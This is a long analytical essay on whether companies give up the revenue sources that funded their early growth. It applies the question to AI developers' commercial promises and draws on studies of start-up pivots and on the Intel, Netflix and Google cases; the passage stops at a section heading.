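# Do companies abandon the revenue sources that funded their early growth?

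## What would count as abandoning a revenue source?

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models say that selling those models pays for a larger purpose, above all making AI safe. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic intends for its Claude models, describes commercial success as "central to our mission" because it lets the company study the most advanced models and influence policy and industry norms.

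Companies made claims of this sort long before AI. Drug makers defend their prices by pointing to the research that the revenue funds. Some tobacco and oil companies have promised to move to other products, and a few firms started with an ordinary product meant to finance something more ambitious later. Each promise concerns a revenue source, meaning whatever customers or advertisers pay the company for, such as ads, subscriptions, or a drug. Usually it concerns the company's core business, the activity that brings in most of its revenue or profit at the time. To judge whether a company kept its promise, one first has to know which promise it made.

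### Replacing, spending and refusing

A company can promise to replace a revenue source, as an oil company does when it says it will become a renewable power company. If oil still brings in nearly all its revenue thirty years later, the company has not kept its promise.

A company can instead promise to keep the source and spend the proceeds on something else. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did so in October 2025, when it completed a reorganisation that left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business and holding shares in it worth about $130 billion. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the more the company succeeds, the more those shares will be worth and the more the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy. The Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", technical work to maximise AI's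 benefits and minimise its risks. OpenAI can keep depending on ChatGPT without breaking this promise, because the plan requires ChatGPT to keep earning. It would break the promise if the money went to something else or never arrived.

Finally, a company can refuse a source on principle. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, for example, pledges to keep advertising out of conversations with Claude. It describes a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore causes such as stress and habits, while one with advertisers would also have reason to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic also argues that advertising incentives in ad-supported products have historically tended to expand once they become part of revenue targets and product development. This argument resembles resource dependence theory, which holds that organisations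 come to serve whoever supplies the resources they cannot do without. The same mechanism could apply to the business contracts and subscriptions Anthropic relies on, since revenue targets for these could also distort a company's decisions, though perhaps in less objectionable ways.

A refusal is the easiest of these promises to check, since a single sponsored link would break it, but it may also be the easiest to reverse. Anthropic has said that if it needs to revisit its choice to refuse ads, it will be open about its reasons. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared the same concerns about ads in AI chats before OpenAI decided to pursue them. It is also unclear exactly what the refusal covers. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users, and The Decoder pointed out that the company could earn money from these.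 Refusing a revenue source is easier while other money is plentiful, so the better test is whether a company keeps refusing when money is short.

AI developers mostly promise to keep selling AI and spend the proceeds on stated purposes, though they sometimes refuse a revenue source. Because they generally do not promise to stop selling AI, showing that Google still depends on advertising does not show that they will break their promises. To learn about AI developers from the history of other companies, we need to ask separately whether those companies kept their old revenue source and whether they did the spending they promised. A company might never leave its first business and still fund everything it said it would.

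### Measuring what remains of a source

There are three obvious ways to measure how far a company has moved away from a revenue source: the source's share of revenue, its share of profit, and its absolute size. These measures can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a company's advertising revenue grows from 100 to 300 while a new business grows from 0 to 100. Advertising falls from 100% of revenue to 75%. The company can truthfully say it is diversifying, but it earns three times as much from advertising as before, and advertising supplied two thirds of its growth. If a second company's advertising revenue shrinks from 100 to 60 while its new business reaches 20, advertising also makes up 75% of its revenue, even though it earns 40% less from advertising than before.

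| | Advertising before | Advertising after | New business after | Advertising's share after | Change in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing company | 100 | 300 | 100 | 75% | +200% |
| Shrinking company | 100 | 60 | 20 | 75% | −40% |

The share alone doesn't distinguish these two companies. It falls whenever the new business grows faster than the old one, which is easy for a business that starts near zero, and it falls immediately if the company buys another firm.

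Revenue often diversifies before profit does, because new businesses tend to lose money at first. If the growing company keeps 40% of its advertising revenue as profit, it earns 120 from advertising. If the new business loses 20, total profit is 100, and advertising accounts for 120% of it. The company has become less dependent on advertising for revenue but not for profit, and profit is the better guide to what the managers can afford to lose.

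Price changes can make a revenue source's absolute size misleading. A cigarette maker that sells 20% fewer cigarettes at a 50% higher price takes in 20% more money. The number of cigarettes sold is the right measure if the company promised to reduce the harm they do, while revenue and profit are the right measures if it promised to depend on them less. Comparisons over long periods also need to adjust for inflation, or almost any surviving business will seem to have grown.

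A company can reasonably be said to have abandoned a revenue source if revenue from it keeps falling in absolute terms while the company could still have earned good money from it, though there is no single threshold.

### Leaving by choice

The last clause of that standard matters because companies lose revenue sources for many reasons that have nothing to do with keeping a promise. Demand may collapse, as it did for photographic film. A government may ban the product. A drug's patent may expire, allowing rivals to copy it, and its revenue then usually drops sharply whatever the company does. These losses show whether a company can adapt, but they are very weak evidence of whether it would give up money it could have kept.

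Selling a business is harder to classify. The seller has left, and its accounts will show that, but the buyer keeps selling the same product to the same customers. The sale may therefore fulfill a promise about the company's own dependence on the revenue, but not one about the product's effect on the world.

It can be hard to tell whether a company chose to leave a business or was forced out, since managers often leave because they expect the business to decline or expect a law against it. It helps to know whether the source was still growing when the company began to withdraw and whether rivals went on earning from it afterwards. If competitors made good profits from the product for another twenty years, the company that left gave something up.

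### Where the promised money comes from

A company that promises to spend its proceeds on a larger purpose should be judged by its surplus, not its revenue. Surplus is the revenue left after running costs and the investment needed to keep up with rivals. Using the surplus from one activity to fund another is called cross-subsidy.

Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and running costs of 50, and must spend 40 on new development to keep level with competitors. Its surplus is 10. The next year, revenue and running costs both double, to 200 and 100, but rivals have raised their spending so much that keeping level now costs 110. The company now has a shortfall of 10, so no cross-subsidy is possible that year, even if its managers sincerely intend one.

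Such a company can still spend on its wider purpose if investors pay. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market flotation and a further $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors' money can fund safety research as well as customers' money can, but investors expect a return, so it only postpones the question of surplus. The OpenAI Foundation's shares raise a similar difficulty. Their value reflects what investors expect the company to earn in the future, and the Foundation has to sell shares or collect dividends before it can spend much of that value.

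It is also hard to separate spending to keep up with rivals from spending on a company's purpose. Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that safety research needs the largest models. It reasoned that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. If all of that is right, part of the money spent matching rivals is also safety spending. But a company could put its whole budget into bigger models and describe every dollar as serving its mission, and an outsider would struggle to contradict it.

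Anthropic has acknowledged that people in the field dispute whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, counted as safety research, since it also made models more valuable to sell. Anthropic's view is that it did. A stricter count is more useful for checking whether a company kept a promise. Safety spending, meaning the money, staff and computing power that go into making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, is good evidence of a kept promise only to the extent that the company would not have spent it anyway to improve the product.

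### Mission drift

A company can keep its accounts in order and its promises technically intact while its decisions gradually move away from its mission, the purpose it states for itself beyond earning money. This is usually called mission drift, an idea that comes largely from research on social enterprises. The standard example is microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people. Some raised the size of their loans and so moved towards wealthier clients, and in 2011 the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus accused several lenders of drifting towards profit.

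In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao extended the concept of drift to companies in general and redefined it as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they take it to stand for. They also denied that drift is always bad, because an organisation that never departs from its old pattern may fail to respond to a changing world. Their account explains why drift provokes such anger, but it is awkward for a study of whether companies keep promises, since a company that changed course in secret would not have drifted until outsiders noticed. Such a study would do better to track companies' decisions.

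A company can change the mission it is judged by, as one of their examples shows. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had long said that the company existed "to make the world more open and connected". As criticism grew over its handling of users' data and its role in elections, the leadership announced a new mission about building community. Grimes and colleagues call such efforts to manage the gap "mission work", which can include real changes in conduct as well as new words. The comparison should use the older, dated wording, because anyone who judges a company by its current mission statement will miss drift that the company has already written into it.

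A mission also has to be definite enough to drift from. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, objected to Grimes and colleagues that theorists need an account of "mission" before they can give one of "drift". This objection applies with some force to AI developers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Since developing advanced AI is also the business, most commercial decisions will fit that purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is more specific, dividing success into five goals, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that law backs up safety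 practice. The company chose those goals and assesses itself against them, but outsiders can at least use them to judge its conduct.

The most telling evidence comes from decisions in which pursuing the mission would reduce revenue. When the same choice serves both, a company that cares only about revenue behaves like one that cares about its mission.

### Which companies make useful comparisons

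A company's history is relevant here if the company publicly promised or tried to abandon a revenue source in one of these ways, and if outsiders can check its revenue figures. Google, the large social media companies, drug makers, tobacco and oil companies, and a few firms with a declared mission meet both conditions. They are not a random sample, and their differences from other companies affect what we can conclude from them.

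Companies tend to make public promises about a revenue source when somebody objects to it, so the cases lean towards controversial and very profitable products, which are the hardest to give up. The cases also leave out firms that changed business quietly, so they probably understate how often companies move on. Estimating the actual rate requires broader samples. For example, *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) followed 50 venture-backed firms from early business plan to public company and found that their lines of business stayed remarkably stable.

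Requiring checkable figures biases the record. Detailed accounts come mostly from large listed companies, so the record includes few firms that gave up their main source of income and went under. It also includes few companies owned by families or foundations, which often publish less. These owners face less pressure from outside shareholders, so they probably find it easier to give up revenue on principle. If they do, a record made up mostly of listed companies understates how often companies give up revenue on principle, by an amount that nobody can estimate from listed companies alone.

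## How often do firms leave their first business, and what makes them leave?

Firms that go public have rarely changed their line of business before doing so. Kaplan and colleagues found that only one of their 50 venture-backed firms had, though that number depends a good deal on how they defined a change.

### Fifty firms from plan to public company

For each firm, they obtained an early business plan or the memo that a venture capital fund (a fund that buys stakes in young companies) wrote when considering whether to invest. The median firm was 23 months old at that point and had earned no revenue in its last financial year. They compared this document with the prospectus the firm filed when it went public, typically 34 months later, and with an annual report from about three years after that. They counted a firm as having changed its line of business if it offered markedly different products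 or services, or sold to a completely different set of customers. Otherwise, they judged whether the business had broadened, narrowed or stayed about the same.

The one firm that changed had planned a new computing platform and ended up with an operating system, so even it stayed in personal computing. Of the other 49, 43% kept roughly the same business between writing a business plan and going public, 45% broadened it and 12% narrowed it. The researchers acknowledged that these judgements are partly subjective, so they checked them against an independent directory of technology companies. The directory listed 22 of the firms, and its descriptions matched their judgements for all 22.

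A bigger difficulty is that a firm can change its revenue source without leaving its line of business. One firm in the sample planned a system for very small online payments, but by the time it went public it was selling direct marketing and advertising. Kaplan and colleagues classed it as having broadened its business, which their definition allows, but it had presumably come to rely on different payers. The share of firms that changed who pays them is therefore probably higher than one in fifty.

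The people running these firms changed much more often than the business did. When the firms went public, 72% still had the chief executive named in the business plan, but three years later only 44% did. By then, about a quarter of the next four most senior executives remained. Investors have long argued about whether to back the "jockey" (the managers) or the "horse" (the business). In Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, Steven Kaplan favored the horse because these firms had kept their businesses while replacing many of their managers.

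A founder who promises that the first product will one day give way to something better is often gone within six years, while the product is still there. Founders held the top job at 77% of the firms that had a chief executive when they wrote their plans, and at 38% by the time of the later annual report. A successor inherits the product's revenue and may feel less bound by the founder's promise.

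The 50 firms might have been unusual, since most of them went public during the technology boom of 1998 to 2000 and the researchers got the plans from venture capitalists they knew. So they repeated the analysis with American firms that went public in 2004. They started with a list of 306 and removed investment trusts, spin-offs, former buyouts and similar cases, which left 106 start-ups, 18 of them without venture backing. Eight of the 106 (7.5%) had changed their original line of business. The rate was 8.0% for the venture-backed firms and 5.6% for the others, but the gap means little because only one of the 18 firms without venture backing had changed. The median change came seven years before the firm went public, when most of the eight probably had little revenue to lose.

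### Young firms that change course

Interviews with founders give a very different impression. For *The origin and evolution of new business*, Bhidé (1999) interviewed the founders of 100 companies from the 1989 Inc. 500, a magazine's list of the fastest-growing private companies in the United States. More than a third had significantly altered their first concept, and another third had altered it moderately. Many had little to depart from, since 41% had started with no business plan and only 28% had written a full one, according to *How Entrepreneurs Craft Strategies That Work* (Bhidé, 1994), an earlier article on the same interviews.

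Lack of money explains much of this. A quarter of these founders began with less than $5,000, and their companies grew mainly on their own earnings. A firm with so little money cannot spend years waiting for its first idea to work. The founders of Factor-Fox set out to raise money for good causes by direct mail. Prospective clients would not pay for a large mailing by an unknown firm, so the founders switched to telephone fundraising, which needed no big payment up front. Eaglebrook Plastics began by buying and reselling scrap plastic. As scrap became less profitable, it moved into recycling bottles, and by the early 1990s it was one of the country's largest recyclers of its kind of plastic.

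WordPerfect, whose history Bhidé also tells, is closer to the pattern of a first business funding a second. Its founders could not raise money for a word-processing program, so they worked as contract programmers. One contract, for the city of Orem, Utah, helped fund the program they released for the IBM personal computer in 1983. That program later led its market. The founders left contract work because they had something better to do, and they gave up little income.

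Bhidé relied on founders' memories, and successful founders may enjoy telling stories of clever improvisation. Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023), in *What is a pivot?*, avoided this problem by observing decisions as firms made them. ("Pivot" is a start-up term for a change of strategy.) They followed seven young energy and clean-technology firms for years and examined 93 decisions in which changing strategy was an option. The firms changed their strategy in 21 of these decisions and kept it in the other 72.

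The entrepreneurs all described themselves as open to pivoting, but they changed only when new information contradicted or expanded what they believed about their firm and its market. Kirtley told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that, as an outsider, she had often expected a change that never came. One firm, whose product was the size of a room, considered building a small demonstration model because investors kept asking to see something that worked. Its managers decided against it because they thought a model would prove nothing, and they took a couple more years to raise the money they needed.

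Firms that did change mostly did so piece by piece. They tended to respond to bad news by dropping something, such as a product or a type of customer, and to good news by adding something. For example, a firm developing a microchip discovered that it could build a product from off-the-shelf parts, and it added that product while keeping the chip. Outsiders later describe the accumulation of these steps as a pivot. One firm needed 18 decisions over about two years to switch from selling devices in several industries to selling services in one.

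Opportunities led to change more often than problems did, but an opportunity usually leads a firm to add a new product rather than abandon an old one. In a study that included an experiment with 1,945 entrepreneurs, Allen, Combs and colleagues similarly found that changes that began with an opportunity were slow and partial, while those that began with a threat to the firm's survival were fast and comprehensive.

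These findings conflict less with those of Kaplan and colleagues than they seem to, partly because the researchers looked at different stages of a firm's life. Bhidé's founders were describing how they tried to find something that sold, whereas Kaplan and colleagues began with firms that had already persuaded a fund to back a particular idea, or were about to. Bhidé wrote that radical changes are less likely in start-ups with venture funding. Funds have reasons to prefer stability. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2005) suggested in *What Are Firms?*, an earlier version of their study, that funds may select businesses that do not depend too heavily on any one person. Their contracts then let them replace managers who disappoint.

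The definitions also differ. Silton-Bookman Systems, one of Bhidé's examples, planned to sell personnel software to small companies but ended up selling large ones a program for registering people on training courses. Bhidé counted that as a change of both product and market, but under the stricter rule it might well have counted as a narrowing.

### What a sample of survivors hides

Kaplan and colleagues studied only firms that had gone public. They left out firms that failed or were bought by a competitor before going public, and firms that survived as private companies, because those firms' documents are hard to get. This could make firms seem much less likely to leave their first business than they are.

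Studies of listed firms could understate how often young firms change their line of business. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young firms change. If firms that change are usually in trouble, perhaps only 1% of them go public, compared with 5% of the other 700. The listed firms will then include 3 that changed and 35 that didn't, so a researcher who studies only listed firms will find that 8% changed, when the true rate is 30%. The rate among the 2004 IPOs was close to 8%. If firms that changed were just as likely to go public as those that didn't, the rate among listed firms would be accurate. We can't tell from the data which case is closer to the truth.

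Some evidence suggests that a good starting position helps firms survive long enough to be counted. In *Measuring Founding Strategy*, Guzman and Li used archived websites to measure how much a start-up's first sales pitch differed from those of established public companies. Firms near the top of that scale were about 30% more likely than those near the bottom to have gone public or been acquired by their tenth year. Guzman and Li did not claim that distinctiveness caused the success. If it did, the firms with the best first ideas would have had the least reason to abandon them and the best chance of appearing in the sample.

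Kaplan and colleagues advised investors to care more about a firm's business than about its managers, and doubted that data on failed firms would overturn that advice. They may be right. On how often firms leave their first business, the safest conclusion from their data is narrower, that few successful firms change direction in the few years before and after going public. The data show little about firms that die young, and nothing about what a company does twenty years later, since they end about three years after it goes public.

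### Why an established firm stays

A firm with a large and profitable first business has reasons to keep it that a start-up lacks. The broadest is resource dependence. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who set out the theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), argued that an outsider's hold over an organisation depends on how important the resource it supplies is, how much say it has over who gets that resource, and how few other suppliers there are. A company that makes 60% of its sales to one retailer must take that retailer's views seriously, but if the same sales were spread over a million households, it could ignore any one of them, though not what most of them want.

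Pfeffer and Salancik expected organisations to try to escape dependence, for instance by diversifying or by merging with a supplier. This makes their theory realistic but hard to refute, since it is consistent with both a firm that serves its main customers and a firm that tries to need them less. The theory is more useful for identifying whom a firm will find it hard to disappoint than for predicting whether the firm will leave its first business.

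In *Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms* (1996), Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower argue that senior executives allocate a company's money by choosing among proposals that middle managers have already filtered. Middle managers who want successful careers back projects with an obvious market, which is the company's existing customers. Products that those customers don't want therefore struggle to get engineers and money, even if the company invented them.

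Their main evidence came from makers of computer disk drives. In the mid-1980s, engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of the 5.25-inch drives used in desktop computers, built working 3.5-inch drives. Marketing staff showed them to Seagate's best customers, who wanted more storage and did not care much about size. Seagate shelved the project, which was not a stupid decision given what those customers wanted. Former employees of Seagate and another drive maker then helped start Conner Peripherals, which sold small drives to makers of portable computers.

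The replacement effect applies even to a company with perfect foresight and no office politics. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry, because the monopolist already earns monopoly profits. The same reasoning applies to an established seller, or incumbent, facing a newcomer. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 a year from its current product. A new product would earn 130 a year but end sales of the old one, and developing it would cost the equivalent of 50 a year. The newcomer would gain 130 a year, more than the cost of development. The incumbent would gain only 30, because it would lose the 100 it already earns, so it does better not to develop the new product.

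The calculation changes once the incumbent expects the newcomer to launch anyway, because the old product's profit will then collapse, say to 10, whatever the incumbent does. If the incumbent launches too and they split the market evenly, it earns 65, a gain of 55 that just covers the cost of launching.

| | Yearly profit without launching | Yearly profit from launching | Gain | Gain after development cost of 50 |
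|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, alone in the new market | 0 | 130 | 130 | 80 |
| Incumbent that expects no rival | 100 | 130 | 30 | −20 |
| Incumbent that expects a rival | 10 | 65 | 55 | 5 |

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the threat of entry can lead a monopolist to invest more in a new technology than a newcomer would. The monopolist may have more to gain from securing the technology first, because one seller usually makes more profit alone than two competitors make together. An incumbent moves when it expects its old profit to disappear. While that profit looks safe, replacing it means shareholders give up money they could expect to keep receiving.

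Christensen and Arrow disagree about what happens when the old business starts to decline. Arrow's account implies that the obstacle to leaving disappears, so a sensible firm leaves. Christensen's implies that it may remain, because the remaining customers still ask for the old product and the managers who serve them still write the proposals. Intel and Netflix both left their first business, and together the two cases give each account some support.

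### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel introduced the first commercially successful dynamic random access memory chip, or DRAM, in 1970. These chips hold the data a computer is working on, and they paid for much of the company's early growth. Burgelman (1991) writes in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*, a Stanford business school teaching case, that Intel had historically regarded itself as "the DRAM company". Andy Grove, then its president, later recalled that even ten years into the business, memory chips usually meant Intel (passage reprinted by Commoncog).

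*Fading Memories* (1994), Burgelman's study of Intel's exit from DRAM, found that the company's share of DRAM sales fell from more than 80% in 1974 to about 1% in 1984. Japanese producers had overtaken it, with more automated factories and fewer defective chips. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies to Turn Adversity into Profits* describes a similar pattern in several semiconductor products, which American firms invented and then lost control of once the industry settled on a standard design.

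Meanwhile Intel's microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, were selling well and competing with memory for room in the same factories. When capacity was short, Intel gave it to the products that earned the highest margin per wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. As memory prices fell, production planners following this rule gave processors more and more of the factories, though nobody had decided that Intel should leave memory. Burgelman argued that middle managers had in effect made that choice during 1983 and 1984, and that top management endorsed it afterwards.

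Top management found it much harder to leave the memory business. Intel's research budget for memory stayed high while its factory space shrank, partly because the memory engineers worked out how to make circuits smaller, and the whole company relied on that skill. Grove described the decision to leave in a memoir that Granneman quotes in *Intel's ups and downs*. He asked Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered at once that the new chief executive would get out of memories.

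Intel told its staff on October 10, 1985 that it was leaving the DRAM memory business, according to The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*. By then the business was no longer bringing in money worth protecting. Intel reported that its revenue fell 16% that year, from a record $1.6 billion, and its profit essentially disappeared. In their letter to shareholders for 1986, reprinted in A Letter Day's *Letter #15*, Grove and Moore wrote that Intel had become a minor participant in a crowded market where firms were losing money. Intel still raised research spending by $33 million in 1986, to $228 million, or 18% of revenue. The strategy scholar Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, pointed out that the choice was easier because processors were already profitable and growing.

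Memory chips could still make money after Intel left the business. Micron, an American rival, stayed in and eventually became one of the three largest DRAM makers in the world. But Intel had almost no market share left to give up, and it would have had to spend heavily on new factories to win one back. Its exit is good evidence that a company can survive the loss of the product that made its name, but very little evidence that companies will sacrifice profitable revenue.

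Intel's margin rule moved capacity towards whatever earned most per wafer, which happened to be the newer product. For Christensen's disk-drive makers, the new product was cheaper and earned less, so a rule that always favoured the higher margin would have kept them in their old business. Such a rule helps a firm leave only when the new product already earns more than the old one.

### Netflix's exit from DVDs

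Netflix replaced its first business, renting DVDs by post, with streaming. It started the rentals in 1998 and added streaming in 2007, at first as a free extra for subscribers. For several years it sold the two as one package, and DVD subscribers in effect paid for the early streaming service.

In July 2011 Netflix split a $9.99-a-month plan that included streaming and one disc at a time into two plans at $7.99 each, so anyone who wanted both now paid 60% more. In September its chief executive, Reed Hastings, announced that the DVD service would become a separate company called Qwikster, with its own website and billing. In an explanation close to the replacement effect, he wrote that companies like AOL, a dial-up internet provider, and Borders, a bookseller, had failed at new things because they were afraid of hurting their original business.

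Customers hated it. Netflix lost about 800,000 American subscribers in the third quarter of 2011, and within a few months its shares had fallen by roughly 75%. It dropped Qwikster in October, before the new site had opened, but kept the separate prices. In November it raised $400 million from investors. The attempt to make customers deal with two companies failed, but the financial separation survived, so anyone who read the accounts could see how much the old business was worth.

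In 2012 Netflix's American DVD business made a contribution profit (revenue minus the direct costs of the service and its marketing) of about $540 million on $1.1 billion of revenue. Streaming in the United States made about $350 million on almost twice as much revenue, and streaming abroad lost about $390 million. Streaming therefore lost money overall, and DVDs supplied all the profit that Netflix had to spend on it. Yet Netflix had almost stopped advertising the DVD service. A rule like Intel's would have sent money to DVDs instead, so this exit needed executives who were willing to favor the business with lower margins.

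That makes Netflix a better example than Intel of a company choosing to leave its first business, though an imperfect one. Hastings expected the internet to make posted discs obsolete whatever Netflix did, and other companies were already streaming films. In the table above, Netflix is the incumbent that expected a rival. It also kept earning money from DVDs, posting discs to a shrinking number of subscribers for another eleven years until it closed the service in September 2023. In 2022, its last full year, the service brought in about $146 million, less than 0.5% of Netflix's $31.6 billion revenue.

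Netflix also refused to sell advertising for a long time, and Hastings repeatedly ruled it out. The company lost more than a million subscribers in the first half of 2022, and that November it launched a cheaper plan with advertisements. Netflix had been able to give up DVDs because it had a growing business to replace them, but it accepted advertising when growth stopped.

### What the exits share, and a dissent

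Intel and Netflix each had a replacement business growing in-house before the old one closed. In both cases the old business was also shrinking for reasons the company could not control, so neither gave up income that looked likely to last. Both replacements used what the company already had. Intel made processors in factories that had made memory, with techniques its memory engineers had developed, and Netflix sold streaming to people who already paid it for films.

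Kaplan and colleagues would have recorded neither exit, because their window ended three years after a firm went public. Intel went public in 1971 and left memory fourteen years later. Netflix went public in 2002 and started streaming in 2007. Even within the window, they might have classed streaming as a broadening of the business, since it delivered films to the same customers.

People tell these two stories because they ended well. A company that dropped a declining business for a promising one and then went bankrupt would test the conditions equally well, but it is less likely to become a business school case. So the conditions may be necessary for a successful exit but far from sufficient.

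The historian Jill Lepore made a similar complaint about Christensen's evidence in *The New Yorker* in 2014, objecting that several of the firms he described as victims had done quite well. Seagate, for example, started selling 3.5-inch drives a few years late, possibly because of its budgeting, but it remained one of the largest drive makers and bought Conner Peripherals in 1996.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and asked 79 experts on the industries involved whether each one fit. The theory required that the established firms were steadily improving their products, had improved them beyond what customers needed, could have responded to the newcomer but didn't, and suffered as a result. Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) had all four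 elements. King and Baatartogtokh found that other causes often explained the firms' trouble better, such as the burden of old costs or a change in the scale at which production was profitable.

Requiring all four elements is a strict test. A firm whose products had not overshot customers' needs would fail it, even if the firm had denied a new product funding in just the way Christensen described. Expert opinion about events decades old is also weak evidence. But if the critics are even partly right, many firms stayed in an old business for reasons other than how they budgeted, and some had no good alternative. Others stayed because the old business was still their best one, as Google and Meta did while their advertising revenue kept growing.

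## Did Google move away from advertising?

Google's advertising revenue has grown every year, reaching about $295 billion in 2025. If a company abandons a revenue source only when revenue from it keeps falling, Google has not abandoned advertising. But advertising has fallen from nearly all of Google's revenue to less than two thirds, and the company's founders initially opposed it.

### What the founders feared

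In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described a prototype search engine called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix on advertising, they predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

Brin and Page's first example came from their prototype. One of its top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which scored highly on PageRank, their method of ranking pages by the links between them. A search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to them. The second example was a major search engine that did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that search, which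 a better engine would have made unnecessary. Brin and Page argued from these examples that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want, so improving the engine reduces its income from ads.

Brin and Page worried most about bias that nobody could detect. People had objected loudly when a search engine called OpenText reportedly sold places at the top of its results. But Brin and Page thought the market would probably tolerate an engine that quietly added a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtracted a little from those of their competitors. They concluded that there had to be a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm".

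### From licences to AdWords

Google became a company later that year. At first it charged other websites, such as Netscape, to use its search engine, but this earned very little. According to socalTECH's *Google Files $2.7B IPO, Exposes Applied Semantics Financials* (2004), its revenue in 1999 was $220,000.

Google started selling text ads next to its search results in early 2000. Technology shares then began to crash, and in October Google opened AdWords, which let businesses buy ads online without a salesperson. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that anxious investors pushed the founders to set aside their dislike of advertising. The two venture capital firms that led a $25 million investment in Google in 1999 certainly wanted it to find a way to make money. But Google was already selling ads before the crash, so the dates only partly fit her account.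 Investor pressure better explains how hard Google worked on advertising afterwards than why it started.

A new version of AdWords in 2002 dealt with part of the 1998 objection. Advertisers paid only when somebody clicked, and Google ranked ads by the bid multiplied by how often people clicked. An ad with a $1 bid that 1% of viewers click is worth 1 cent each time Google shows it. An ad with a 50-cent bid that 3% click is worth 1.5 cents, so it goes on top. This gave Google a reason to show ads that people found useful, but it still had no financial reason to make the unpaid results so good that nobody needed the ads.

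By 2001 advertising supplied 77% of Google's revenue. Licensing and other income grew from about $19 million that year to $46 million in 2004, when it was only about 1% of the total. Google outgrew its first revenue source without giving up any income, though Brin and Page did set aside their objections to ad-funded search. Many of the founders Bhidé interviewed likewise changed course when they had little income to lose.

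### The 2004 letter

Google filed its *Form S-1* (2004), the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public, on April 29, 2004. In the accompanying *Founders' IPO Letter*, Brin and Page told future shareholders that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. They also warned that the usual structure of a public company might threaten its independence.

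In 1998, Google's founders proposed keeping search in universities to deal with the problem of advertising. In their letter, they instead promised to keep ads and results apart, as a newspaper does with its advertisements and articles. They called the results "unbiased and objective" and wrote, "we do not accept payment for them", in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Google IPO Filing Leaves Out a Lot*. Danny Sullivan, who edited a newsletter about search engines, pointed out that Google also placed ads on other companies' websites, so it had a financial reason to send people to those sites even if nobody paid for a ranking. He wanted Google to name its largest advertising partners so that outsiders could judge for themselves.

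The letter's best-known line was "Don't be evil", which the founders explained as doing good things for the world even if the company gave up some short-term gains. The phrase is too vague for anyone to show that Google broke it. In 2018 Google removed it from the opening of its code of conduct but kept it in the last line. In 2025 Google dropped a more specific pledge, not to use its AI for weapons.

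The promise about philanthropy was easier to check. Brin and Page said that Google would contribute employee time and about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form" to a foundation, which they hoped might one day have a greater overall effect on the world than Google.

In October 2005 Google announced that it would devote the value of three million shares, then roughly $900 million, to this work over up to 20 years, along with 1% of its annual profits. It gave $90 million to a new Google Foundation that year. But most of the work went through Google.org, a division of the company rather than an independent charity.

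That choice mattered a great deal for the equity part of the promise. Stock splits have since turned three million shares into 120 million. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report on Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives an after-hours share price of about $291. At that price, the shares would be worth about $35 billion. A foundation that owned them would have had to sell some to make grants, but it would probably still be one of the largest in the world.

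Whether Google kept its promise to give 1% of its profit depends on what counts as giving. In 2017 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pledged $1 billion in grants over five years. Alphabet earned about $241 billion in net profit from 2018 to 2022, so the grants would cover less than half of the $2.4 billion promised. Google also gives charities free search ads, and counting these at the price other advertisers pay would probably bring the total well above 1%. But free ads cost Google far less than cash grants of the same stated value, and they come from the advertising business, which the giving was supposed to surpass.

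Google's foundation, Google.org, has not come close to eclipsing the company. One of its early projects tried to make renewable energy cheaper than coal, and Google ended it in 2011. Another, Google Flu Trends, estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. It badly overestimated flu levels in the 2012–13 season, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Advertising's share and size

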